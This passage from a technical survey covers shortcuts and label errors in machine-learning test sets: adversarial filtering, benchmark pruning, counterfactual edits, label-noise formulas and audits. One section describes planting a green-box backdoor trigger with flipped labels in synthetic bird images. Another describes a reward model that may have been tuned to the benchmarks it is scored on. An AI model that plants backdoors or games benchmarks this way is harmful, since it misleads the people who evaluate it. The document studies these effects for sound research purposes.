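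They changed the algorithm to filter only the evaluation data. The linear classifiers learn from training examples, which AFLite still removes in limited batches. But each round also deletes every evaluation example with a predictability score of 0.75 or more. This removes the protection against reversal, because the first round could delete all 800 of the film reviews with helpful punctuation. Most of the 18 filters did delete more than half of the evaluation examples in that round.

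Most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent on the full MNLI evaluation set. No model scored above 45 per cent on the version filtered with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33 per cent. Filtering with stronger models produced harder sets on all four datasets, although most models still scored well above guessing on the two multiple-choice ones.

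The order of the models also changed from one filter to the next. Part of this is probably noise, because the strongest filters left all 18 MNLI scores between 35 and 45 per cent. If 1,000 examples remained, a score of 40 per cent would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and models a point apart could easily swap places.

Almost every model fell several places in the ranking on the set it had helped to filter, and none rose, which noise does not explain. To see why this happens, suppose models A, B and C each get 900 of 1,000 examples right, and a researcher keeps only the 100 that A gets wrong. A now scores zero. If B shares 60 of A's errors and C shares 20, B scores 40 per cent and C scores 80 per cent. The new ranking reflects only how closely each model's errors resemble A's. AFLite produces a milder version of this effect because it filters with a separate copy of the model and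 simple classifiers instead of the model's own answers.

Phang and colleagues also checked how much annotators agreed on the examples that remained. Five annotators had labelled each evaluation example in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets include only examples on which at least three agreed. The table gives the average percentage of annotators who chose the recorded label.

| | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
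| All examples | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Deleted in the first round by the strongest filter | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Kept by the weakest filter | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| Kept by the strongest filter | 73.2 | 73.2 |

The lowest possible figure is 60 per cent, so 73.2 is a large fall. On average, 3.7 of the five annotators chose the recorded label, compared with 4.4 on the full MNLI set. (The 88.1 per cent for SNLI matches the human score in Le Bras and colleagues' table, which they calculated from the same five labels.) The low-agreement examples could be difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabelled, and the agreement figures don't show which. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several different models in one filter might reduce the penalty for any single model. It would not solve the low agreement, which appeared with every strong filter.

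Asking people to write difficult examples has a similar drawback. In the second and third rounds of the inference dataset ANLI, crowd workers wrote examples to fool a large RoBERTa model. Most of the 18 models scored about at chance on those rounds, but the large RoBERTa scored markedly below chance. The evidence here is more limited, because only two of the 18 models had been the model that writers tried to fool in any dataset Phang and colleagues examined.

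### Pruning a video benchmark

A filter that uses only part of the input can target a shortcut more directly. Brown and colleagues pruned VSI-Bench, the test about indoor videos, after finding patterns in its answers with their text-only stress test. They wrote a separate rule for each type of question. The rule for object sizes, for example, removed questions whose answer was close to the average for that kind of object. Together the rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54 per cent.

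The table gives LLaVA-Video-7B's scores after fine-tuning on similar questions. The last column follows from the other two because the full score is a weighted average of the scores on the kept and removed questions.

| | All questions | Kept questions | Removed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the video | 57.1 | 48.7 | 64.3 |
| Without the video | 44.7 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| Difference | 12.4 | 16.7 | 8.7 |

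Pruning lowered the blind score by 12.7 points and the score with video by 8.4, so the video makes more difference on the pruned test. The video also made some difference on the removed questions, so pruning discarded some evidence of visual ability.

To check whether the choice of questions mattered, Brown and colleagues removed 54 per cent of them at random in each of ten trials. The difference between the two scores stayed at 12.4 points on average. Random removal changes the size of a test but not, on average, its composition, so the rise to 16.7 points must come from which questions the rules selected. For a second model, Cambrian-S, the difference similarly rose from 19.2 to 26.0 points with pruning but only to 19.4 with random removal. For five other models, which started with lower blind scores, the change was between −0.5 and +2.2 points.

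As a further control, they pruned MMMU, where training on the other questions had added nothing to the blind score. Removing the 100 questions that their method ranked as most exploitable raised the difference for one model from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Across 1,000 random removals of 100 questions, the difference ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the ranking did no better than chance.

Pruning changed the mix of questions in VSI-Bench. The rules removed 85.7 per cent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3 per cent of the easy ones, so the easy ones grew from 4 to 9 per cent of the test and the medium ones shrank from 7 to 2 per cent. The changed mix cannot explain the whole effect, because an automatic version that removed the same fraction of every type still widened the difference to 14.1 points, compared with 12.2 for random removal. A model's score on the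 pruned test is not comparable with a score on the original, so Brown and colleagues released the pruned version as a separate test.

The researchers did not rerun their stress test on the pruned set, and they acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns in the answers, so it is unknown how much a text-only model could still learn from the remaining 2,362 questions. They also say there is no single correct pruned set. They picked 200 questions for removal with a language-model diagnostic and 1,000 with a simpler statistical one, and the two lists shared 68 questions. Two random lists of those sizes would share about 39.

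### Comparing filters fairly

Two filters can also look different just because one removes more than the other. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a program that removes corrupted images from training data. The program sorts images by risk into two, three or four groups and discards the riskier ones. When 5 per cent of the images were corrupted, the two-group version wrongly discarded 10.3 per cent of the good images, the three-group version 29.7 per cent and the four-group version 32.8 per cent.

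The two-group version looked much better, but it also discarded fewer images. Chen and colleagues then made the other two versions discard the same number, starting with the riskiest. About 33.5 per cent of the discarded images were corrupted in all three cases, so the versions were equally good at finding bad images and had differed only in how many they discarded. With 40 per cent corruption, a real difference remained after matching. The same check makes sense for test sets, because a filter that deletes 70 per cent of the questions will usually lower scores more than one that deletes 30 per cent, even if both rank the questions identically.

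*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that kept different numbers of questions. Its main example is MM-AU, a collection of dashcam videos in which every question is "What is the cause of the accident?" and has five possible answers. One stock answer is correct 234 times, so a model that favors it can get those questions right without using the video.

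Their own filter gives each question a shortcut score, T − V. T is high when text-only models choose the right answer confidently, and V is high when adding the video raises the probability that video models assign to that answer. They keep questions with a score of 0.1 or less. The table shows accuracy in per cent for LLaVA-OneVision, a video model that none of the filters used.

| Questions removed | Questions left | Without video | With video | Gain from video |
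|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,453 | 45.7 | 45.5 | −0.2 |
| More than one of four text-only models is right | 1,252 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 |
| Either of two video models is right without the video | 701 | 15.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 |
| Shortcut score above 0.1 | 836 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 7.4 |

Guessing gives 20 per cent, so after filtering with two video models, LLaVA-OneVision, which the filter had not used, scored 5 points below guessing without the video. The two filter models and LLaVA-OneVision presumably favour the same stock answers, and the filter left mainly questions for which those answers are wrong. This reversal also makes the video look more useful than it is. Adding the video raises the score by 8.6 points, but only to 3.5 points above guessing.

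Korkut and colleagues report a gain of −19.9 points for this filter and conclude that it removes questions for which the video is useful. But their own accuracies give a gain of 8.6 points, as shown in the table. On a second benchmark they report −10.65, which is exactly the video accuracy after filtering minus the video accuracy before it. They seem to have subtracted the wrong baseline, so these results do not show that their filter preserves visual questions better.

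They also take the text-only models' low scores on the filtered set, between 11.6 and 19.5 per cent, as confirmation that the filtering works. But low scores were to be expected, because those models' answers helped decide which questions to remove. LLaVA-OneVision provides better evidence, and it still scored 10 points above guessing without the video.

### Editing examples instead

Editing avoids throwing examples away. To make *counterfactually augmented data*, people change as few words as they can to give an example a different label. In one SNLI example, the premise describes two children eating pizza. An editor changed "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, which turned an entailment into a contradiction.

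If the edits leave a cue unchanged, the originals and the edited versions together are clean of it. In the film-review example, suppose an editor reverses the verdict of all 1,000 reviews without changing the punctuation. The exclamation-mark rule is then right for 800 originals and 200 edited reviews, or half of the 2,000. If the editor also makes the punctuation suit the new verdict in a random share f of the edits, the rule is right for all of those reviews and a fifth of the other edited ones. With the 800 originals, that makes 1,000 + 800f of the 2,000 reviews, or 70 per cent at f = 0.5.

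Editing inference examples can make simple cues better predictors of the label. For instance, an editor can quickly create a contradiction by inserting "not", which strengthens the link between negation and that label. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) compared SNLI examples with their crowdsourced edits. Slides for a later talk, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), give the figures. Among examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, 52 per cent of the originals were contradictions, compared with 66 per cent of the edited examples. Among examples in which over 90 per cent of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, the share of entailments rose from 66 to 77 per cent.

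Models trained on the edited data relied on negation more. Joshi and He tested them on MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. The models scored 55.7 per cent, compared with 63.3 for models trained on the same amount of unedited SNLI. On a second test, which adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, the scores were 49.6 and 57.5 per cent.

Edits can also narrow what a dataset covers. Joshi and He sorted the edited inference pairs by type and found 2,760 with a short phrase replaced, 344 with a number or quantity changed and 200 with a negation changed. A model trained only on pairs with inserted words scored 67.8 per cent on pairs with a replaced word, while one trained on ordinary SNLI examples scored 75.2. A test set built from such edits would mostly measure how models handle the changes that editors find easy to make.

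*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found that adding edited training examples had no advantage over adding a similar amount of unedited data. It still recommends editing test sets if experts design the edits to target particular weaknesses. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises are an example of such edits.

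### What filtered scores are good for

The main argument for filtering is that ordinary scores can be badly inflated. RoBERTa scores 92.6 per cent on SNLI and people score 88.1 per cent, but on the filtered set people score 15 points higher than the model. Whatever the exact cause of this reversal, the comparison on the unfiltered set depended on many examples that a linear classifier could predict.

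Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on three versions of SNLI and tested it outside the filtered set, on HANS, a collection of examples designed to defeat simple rules about shared words. The table gives its percentage accuracy on three kinds of example in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it.

| Training data | Same words, any order | Unbroken stretch of the premise | Complete grammatical unit of the premise |
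|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI, 550,000 examples | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random subset, 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| After AFLite, 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The filtered data gave better results than three times as many unfiltered examples. The last figure had a standard deviation of 15 points over five runs. The better results would be hard to explain if AFLite had only removed easy examples at random. On other tests, such as those of logic and word meaning, the filtered and full data gave similar results.

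A model's score on a filtered test set is most informative alongside its scores on the full set and on random subsets of the same size as the filtered set. The drop then shows how much of the full score came from examples that the filter could predict, though some of those may have been easy for legitimate reasons. Two models can also be compared on one filtered set if neither is related to the filter and the difference between their scores is large. A claim that people do better requires people's scores on the same filtered examples, as in the SNLI table. RoBERTa's filtered score of 62.6 per cent does not estimate how often it would be right about ordinary sentences, because sentences do not ordinarily occur in the proportions that AFLite leaves.

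## Mislabelled examples in a clean test set

The strongest AFLite filters left many examples that annotators had disagreed on, and some of those may simply have been mislabelled. Removing an artifact does not correct labels. In the corner-mark task, a photograph can be mislabelled whether or not it has a square.

| | Recorded label is right | Recorded label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No square | A cat without a square, labelled "cat" | A cat without a square, labelled "dog" |
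| Square | A cat with a square, labelled "cat" | A dog with a square, labelled "cat" |

Erasing squares moves photographs from the bottom row to the top, and correcting labels moves them from the right-hand column to the left.

Wrong labels can make a set less clean than it looks, because the definition of "clean" uses the recorded labels. Suppose researchers put squares on 225 of 500 cats and 225 of 500 dogs, but annotators then record 45 of the marked dogs as cats. Now 60 per cent of the marked photographs have the label "cat", compared with 54.5 per cent of all photographs. The square slightly predicts the label, even though it is equally common on cats and dogs. This cannot happen if no photograph has a square.

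### Planting label errors along with the artifact

Some experiments create label errors on purpose. Bareeva and colleagues did this with FunnyBirds, a program that renders artificial birds in three-dimensional scenes. They generated 5,000 birds in each of two classes. They placed a green box near 33 per cent of the birds in class 0 and changed the labels of those birds to class 1, so the box acts as a backdoor trigger. In a second dataset, with ten classes, they added background objects to half of the training pictures in class 0 and changed no labels.

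The table gives accuracy in per cent on correctly labelled test birds.

| Network | Labels flipped: no box | Labels flipped: box | Labels unchanged: no objects | Labels unchanged: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8 | 12.1 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| VGG16 | 98.8 | 27.3 | 91.8 | 97.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 6.1 | 86.6 | 97.0 |

With flipped labels, the networks learned to call any bird near a green box class 1, and the artifact gap is as large as 93 points. With unchanged labels, the gap is negative, presumably because the objects appeared in the test with the class they had accompanied in training. (The box results are also coarse. The percentages fit a test with only 33 boxed birds, all from class 0, and 167 others.)

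In the flipped design, a "clean" test set has no planted label errors, because only boxed birds had false labels and the researchers labelled every test bird correctly. They could do that because a program had drawn the birds to their specifications. With real photographs, deleting the boxed pictures would remove the planted errors but leave those that annotators had made earlier.

Bareeva and colleagues set aside a tenth of the flipped training data for validation, so about 16.5 per cent of the validation labels were also wrong. A model that recognised every bird and ignored the box would have matched only 83.5 per cent of the validation labels, while one that recognised every bird but answered "class 1" whenever it saw a box would have matched all of them. Choosing between the two by validation score would therefore have favoured the model with the backdoor.

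### What random errors do to a score

In a two-class task, a model's answer matches the recorded label when both are right and also when both are wrong. Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, measured accuracy is

(1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a.

If e is 10 per cent and a model is right about 90 per cent of the clean photographs, the model and the label are both right for 81 per cent of them and both wrong for 1 per cent, so the model's measured score is 82 per cent. If the model is right about 60 per cent of the same photographs with squares added, its measured score is 54 + 4 = 58 per cent. The measured gap is therefore 24 points, while the true gap is 30.

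| Wrong labels | Measured score when the true one is 90 | Measured score when the true one is 60 | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 per cent | 86 | 59 | 27 |
| 10 per cent | 82 | 58 | 24 |
| 20 per cent | 74 | 56 | 18 |

A wrong label reverses a photograph's contribution to the gap, so the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If adding a square turns a right answer into a wrong one, the same change on a mislabelled photograph is scored as a wrong answer turning right. When a random 10 per cent of labels are wrong, 90 − 10 = 80 per cent of the gap is left.

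Random labelling errors pull every score towards 50 per cent, so they also raise very low ones. The square rule, which scores 5 per cent on the reversed corner-mark test, would appear to score 14 per cent.

Researchers who know e can correct the measured gap by dividing it by 1 − 2e, which turns 24 back into 30. The division also increases the sampling error, by a quarter in this case, and any error in the estimate of e carries over into the corrected gap.

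Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the general formula. With c classes, a model whose true error rate is r has a measured error rate of

r(1 − ce/(c − 1)) + e.

For two classes the factor is again 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 when 10 per cent of labels are wrong. For ten classes at the same error rate it is 0.89, so label errors shrink the gap less, because a model's wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong label when there are nine possible wrong answers.

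The formula requires that every example has the same chance of being mislabelled and that all wrong labels are equally likely. If the true class is also still the most likely label (for two classes, if e is below 50 per cent), the measured score ranks models correctly. Even many random errors therefore distort the measured difference between two models without changing their order, though chance can still reverse the order in a small test set.

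### Errors that follow a pattern

Annotators rarely make mistakes at random. Suppose they mislabel 2 per cent of the cats and 18 per cent of the dogs, which is still 10 per cent overall. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs tested twice, adding squares cost the model 320 dogs and gained it 20 cats. The dogs now count at 64 per cent of their true weight and the cats at 96, so the measured gap is

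(320 × 0.64 − 20 × 0.96) / 1,000,

or 18.6 points, compared with 24 for random errors at the same overall rate.

Such errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model misclassifies 100 dogs and no cats, and another misclassifies 80 cats and no dogs. The second is better, at 92 per cent correct to the first's 90. But measured against these labels, the first scores 83.6 per cent and the second 82.3, because many of the dogs that the first mistakes for cats are also labelled as cats, so those mistakes count as correct.

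Toner and Storkey's theory supports using mislabelled data to choose a model only when the errors are symmetric. In their experiments on standard image collections, however, accuracy on mislabelled validation data was a good guide to when to stop training, even when the errors were asymmetric. Choosing among successive versions of one network may be easier than comparing two models that behave differently.

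If the errors depend on the photograph as well as its class, the overall error rate is even less informative about the measured gap. With 100 of the 1,000 photographs mislabelled, the measured gap is 10 points if all the errors fall on dogs that the square makes the model call "cat", and it remains 30 if they all fall on photographs for which the square does not change the answer. It rises to 34 if 20 errors fall on cats that the model gets right only because of the square and the other 80 fall on photographs for which the square does not change the answer.

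#### Scores that are too high

A perfect model scores 90 per cent on a test set with 10 per cent wrong labels, because it disagrees with every wrong label. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that no model can score above 1 − e over the whole population of examples, where e is the fraction of wrong labels, and that a model approaching that limit must approach perfect accuracy on the correct labels. The proof assumes that a perfect classifier is possible, that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, and that the right label is always the most likely one.

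A model that scores 95 per cent on this test set must therefore match at least half of the wrong labels, since matching every correct label would only get it to 90. On 1,000 examples, chance would move a perfect model's score by only about a point. So either the errors have a pattern that the model has learned, perhaps from training data labelled by the same people, or the model has been exposed to the test labels. The errors in the green-box validation set have such a pattern, because the box shows exactly which labels are wrong.

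Chen, Ye and colleagues use a toy problem in which a quarter of the labels are wrong to illustrate how a worse model can get a higher score. With eight training points, a classifier can memorise every label, scoring 100 per cent on the training data with a true accuracy of 75 per cent. With 32 points, the same positions recur with conflicting labels, so a classifier can no longer memorise them all. The best training score falls to 75 per cent, and the classifier that achieves it is always correct.

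A score below 1 − e does not rule out this problem. A model may have copied many wrong labels and lost even more points on difficult examples.

### Why filtering collects wrong labels

Filtering a test set raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5 per cent of the labels in a two-class set of 1,000 examples are wrong, and a baseline gives the true answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the label is right. Researchers then keep only the examples where the baseline's answer differs from the recorded label.

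| | Baseline gives the true answer | Baseline gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 950 correct labels | 760, deleted | 190, kept |
| 50 wrong labels | 40, kept | 10, deleted |

Of the 230 examples kept, 40 have wrong labels, which is 17 per cent. The filter has kept four-fifths of the label errors and only a fifth of the correctly labelled examples. In general, if b is the baseline's true accuracy, the share of wrong labels after filtering is

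eb / (eb + (1 − e)(1 − b)).

A more accurate baseline leaves a higher proportion of wrong labels. At 90 per cent accuracy, 32 per cent of the remaining labels are wrong, and at 95 per cent, half are. With three classes, the original figure of 17 per cent rises to 19, because the baseline and the label can both be wrong and still disagree.

A perfect model would score 83 per cent on these 230 examples, because 40 of them have wrong labels. If the true artifact gap were 30 points and the wrong labels were unrelated to the model's answers, the measured gap would be less than 20. But they are probably related, because the baseline answered all 40 correctly. A model that is good at the same examples as the baseline will have correct answers marked wrong. This may partly explain why models fell in the ranking on the sets they had helped to filter.

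### Wrong, disputed and hard examples

Label errors, ambiguous examples and difficult examples all lower scores on a filtered set, so a low score does not show how many labels are wrong. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is a label error, and competent annotators who look again will agree on a different label. A photograph of a cat and a dog side by side is ambiguous, and competent annotators may keep disagreeing however long they look. A photograph of a black cat in a dark room is difficult. Careful annotators agree on the recorded label, but only with effort, and a model may mislabel it.

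It matters whether an example is mislabelled, ambiguous or difficult, because only difficult examples reveal a lack of ability. A perfect model would be marked wrong on every mislabelled example, and its score on ambiguous examples would depend on which defensible answer was recorded. The annotators' original votes often don't show which kind of example it is. If three out of five chose the recorded label, the other two may have been careless, had a good case, or been right.

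Automatic methods also have trouble telling mislabelled examples from hard ones. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, tested seven ways of finding mislabelled training pictures without discarding hard ones. Nobody knows exactly which pictures in an ordinary collection are hard, so they made some harder artificially in a collection with 200 classes. In one version, the hardest classes had a sixteenth as many pictures as the easiest. In another, the hardest classes kept all their variety while the easiest contained altered copies of a few pictures. In the third, they changed pixels slightly to bring pictures closer to the point where a trained network would change its answer. They then replaced labels at random, at rates of up to 40 per cent depending on the class, so that about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

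Each cell below gives the percentage of mislabelled pictures a method caught, followed by the percentage of correctly labelled hard pictures it kept.

| Method | Few pictures | Varied pictures | Close to another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the half with the highest final loss | 69 / 3 | 73 / 38 | 82 / 46 |
| Discard the half with the lowest accuracy during training | 88 / 0.3 | 90 / 41 | 99 / 59 |
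| Group by total loss during training | 52 / 12 | 63 / 69 | 97 / 70 |
| Group by accuracy during training and distance from the class average | 46 / 61 | 43 / 68 | 68 / 77 |

Loss measures how little probability a network gives to the recorded label, so it is high for both wrong labels and hard pictures. On the version with few pictures in the hard classes, discarding by accuracy during training removed 88 per cent of the wrong labels and practically every hard picture. Discarding half of the collection at random would have kept half of the hard pictures.

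The last method is Forouzesh and Thiran's own. They noticed that hard pictures of a class gradually come together in the network's internal representation, whereas mislabelled ones tend to stay apart. Measuring each picture's distance from its class average partway through training therefore helps distinguish the two. The method gave the best balance between catching errors and keeping hard pictures when the hard classes had few pictures, but it missed more than half of the errors in that case. On pictures close to another class, grouping by total loss caught many more errors and kept nearly as many hard pictures.

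These methods also give unreliable estimates of how many labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with about 9 per cent human labelling errors, Forouzesh and Thiran's method flagged 10 per cent of the pictures, and the other six methods flagged 17 to 50 per cent. On a set of animal pictures with about 8 per cent errors, Forouzesh and Thiran's method flagged 3.3 per cent.

Researchers who clean a test set with a method of this kind could easily delete its hard examples and make every model look better. They can avoid this by having people check the flagged examples, at least where people can recognise the right answer.

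### What audits have found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) brought the problem to wide attention. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, and people checked them. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong. Random errors at that rate would reduce a 30-point gap in a two-class task to 28. Models kept the same rankings on the benchmarks after the researchers removed or corrected the errors, as one would expect if the errors were few and fairly random.

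An average can hide places where wrong labels and artifacts occur together. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the pictures in 357 ImageNet classes by how strongly they showed cues that people had judged irrelevant to the class. Models usually did better on the pictures with the strongest cues, but in 15.7 per cent of the classes they did worse. For "car wheel", where the cue was the body of a car, average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the pictures with the strongest cue.

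This happens because a picture labelled "car wheel" may mainly show a car, and ImageNet has separate classes for cars. In the five classes with the largest reversals, 80 per cent of the validation pictures with the strongest cues contained objects from several classes, compared with 8 per cent of those with the weakest. With 50 validation pictures per class, that is about 20 out of 25 pictures compared with two out of 25. The paper treats these pictures as label noise, and some of the training pictures seem to have the wrong label. But a photograph of a car also contains car wheels, so many of the labels are better described as ambiguous.

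Mislabelled examples complicate any comparison between pictures that happen to have a cue and pictures that do not. In the "car wheel" class, choosing pictures without the cue also removes most of the doubtful labels, so the two groups differ in label quality as well as in the cue. Pasting an artifact onto a fixed set of pictures avoids this problem.

#### Twelve benchmarks in Icelandic

Errors can be far more common in test sets that nobody has read. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined samples from 12 Icelandic tests of language models. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, rated each example on three levels: valid, flawed, and incorrect or severely flawed.

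In a sample of 250 questions from HellaSwag-IS, a machine-translated test, none of the three reviewers found a valid example. In a machine translation of school science questions used by one leaderboard, 20 per cent of the examples were valid and 37 per cent were severely flawed. In a different machine translation of the same questions, 55 per cent were valid and 7 per cent were severely flawed. WinoGrande-IS, which people translated and adapted, had no severely flawed examples in a sample of 109.

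Some of the flaws directly affect the answer. One question lists countries and territories, but the correct answer, Turkey, appears as the Icelandic word for the bird. In another test, ScaLA, the developers delete a word from a sentence or swap two neighbouring words, and automatically label the result ungrammatical. In Icelandic, the altered sentence is sometimes still grammatical, which makes the label wrong. For example, deleting the noun from "in this bill" leaves a grammatical phrase. The developers had checked only a random sample of altered Danish sentences to confirm that they were ungrammatical.

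Some of the severely flawed examples are clumsy translations rather than label errors, and a model might still understand them and answer correctly. The raters also often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance, they reached 0.22 on HellaSwag-IS, although there they disagreed only about how bad the examples were. They knew which tests were machine translations, and they did not measure how the flaws affected models' scores.

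#### Wrong answers that strong models reject

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in the answers of 114 language models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Item response theory comes from the study of human examinations. It estimates the ability of each person, or here each model, together with the properties of each question. In the version they used, the probability that a model gives the recorded answer is

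floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor allows for guessing, and the ceiling is how often an extremely able model would agree with the recorded answer. On a hard question with a correct label, weak models fail and strong ones succeed. If the label is wrong, agreement with it tends to fall as ability rises.

To detect this, Land and Bikel first set aside questions on which the models' answers were tied or unanimous. They fitted the curve to each of the remaining 19,164 questions twice, with the ceiling at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the 874 questions for which the second fit was better.

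GPT-5.4, a language model, then assessed the labels, given other models' arguments for the recorded answer and for the leading alternative. It classified 81 per cent of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective (both answers were acceptable), against 3 per cent of the unflagged ones. But there are about 20 times as many unflagged questions, so these rates imply roughly 700 bad questions among the flagged and 550 among the rest. The method is therefore good for finding questions to check, but it misses a large share of the bad ones.

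The flagged questions made up less than 1 per cent of a set of school mathematics questions but 32 per cent of the hardest conversational questions in RM-Bench, a test of how well models choose the better of two answers. Each of these hardest questions pairs a short answer, labelled as the better one, with a more detailed answer into which the developers inserted an error. Sometimes the detailed answer is better even with the error. Land and Bikel traced other bad labels to mistakes that developers copied from older datasets and to questions with no single best answer.

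Their check is limited because GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model and may give the same answers that caused a question to be flagged. Leaving it out of the 114 hardly changed the ranking of suspicious questions, but that does not rule out errors common to all strong models. A flag can also be wrong when strong models choose the same plausible wrong answer while weak models guess. Land and Bikel think this happened with six flagged questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. They had assumed that all GPQA labels were correct, so some of the six may actually be mislabelled. They describe a flag as a reason to review a question, not to change its label.

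One result supports the suspicion about scores that are too high. Six of the 114 models were reward models, which score other models' answers and are often used in training them. On flagged questions that ask which answer is better, one of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the recorded answer 78 per cent of the time, while its peers agreed 38 per cent of the time. The method flags questions whose recorded answers strong models reject, which partly explains the low agreement but not why one model differs so much from the others.

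Skywork-Reward V2's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which may overlap with the benchmarks. They may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, to do well on these tests. They have not released the training data for this version, so Land and Bikel could not tell which explanation is right. Where a flagged label really is wrong, a model that matches it raises its benchmark score by choosing the worse answer.

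## Whether a test set can be shown free of every shortcut

Researchers found the shortcuts and wrong labels described so far by checking for them. To prove the stronger claim that a test set contains no shortcut of any kind, they would need a definition that separates shortcuts from legitimate evidence and a way to check everything that might meet that definition.

### Treating every predictive word as an artifact

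*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the strictest definition. They argue that in a language-understanding task no single feature should carry any information about the label, and that any feature that does is an artifact. Their features are mostly words. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and reads the rest before deciding. When the classes are equally common, their ideal dataset is clean with respect to every word at once.

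They also describe how a correlation with one word can arise. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, but the people collecting the reviews discard a fraction r of the unfavourable ones that contain it. Favourable reviews then make up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining reviews that contain the word. Discarding 8 per cent raises that share from 50 to 52 per cent. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not lower it.

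To detect such words, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word told nothing. For a word with 52 per cent favourable reviews where 50 is expected, z is 4 if the word occurs 10,000 times and 0.4 if it occurs 100 times. Chance alone would produce a z of 4 or more about once in 30,000 tries, while 0.4 is unremarkable. The bias is the same in both cases, so a small dataset can pass simply because it is small. Gardner and colleagues saw this when they tested a random 24 per cent of the SNLI training examples and found far fewer artifacts than in the full collection.

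SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so testing each at the 1 per cent level would produce about 280 false alarms. Dividing the 1 per cent by the number of words corrects for this and raises the required z to about 5. With three labels, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with the same label at least about 57 per cent of the time to count as an artifact, and a word that occurs 10,000 times only about 36 per cent. A very large number of words still qualified, and the two with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to".

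Models seem to pick up these slight correlations. The researchers gave a trained model a single word as one sentence and left the other empty. For each SNLI label, they tested the 50 words most strongly linked to it and the 50 most weakly linked. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the strongly linked words. The researchers concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural.

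Even Gardner and colleagues do not call every predictive feature an artifact. In a second dataset, the task is to decide whether a phrase belongs with a verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or with a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". The combination of "have" and "of" almost always indicates the noun, but they exempt it because English grammar hardly permits anything else. The exception is sensible, but they needed their knowledge of English to make it, because the z-test cannot distinguish a rule of grammar from a habit of the people who wrote the examples.

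### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) also see no obvious reason to stop at single words in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They give an example training set of four phrases.

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Favourable |
| very bad | Unfavourable |
| not good | Unfavourable |
| not bad | Favourable |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set is clean of all four. A model can nevertheless get every phrase right by memorising the pairs, without learning what "not" does. It would then see "very good" inside "not very good" and call it favourable. (The code words that Feng and colleagues added to SNLI exploit the same gap.)

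If the pairs were balanced too, a model could learn nothing from the examples. To make "very good" uninformative, we would have to add a second copy labelled "unfavourable", and each of the other three phrases would also need a copy with the opposite label. Every phrase in the resulting eight examples would have both labels, and half the labels would be wrong. Schwartz and Stanovsky make this point with a logical function instead of phrases, and then generalise it: balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, removes all the information in a dataset. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep the task.

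Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that anyone should want a dataset free of every shortcut. People who receive a gift are usually happy, so a reader who is told only about the gift does well to assume the recipient is happy. Balancing the data to remove that correlation would stop a model from learning a useful default. This objection is stronger for training data than for test data. A test set can include many disappointed recipients, to check whether a model uses what the text says about them, without teaching any model that gifts make people unhappy. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations and can help models generalise.

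### Why calling a feature a shortcut takes a judgement

A feature can predict the label even when changing the feature would not change the correct label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that neither of these properties implies the other.

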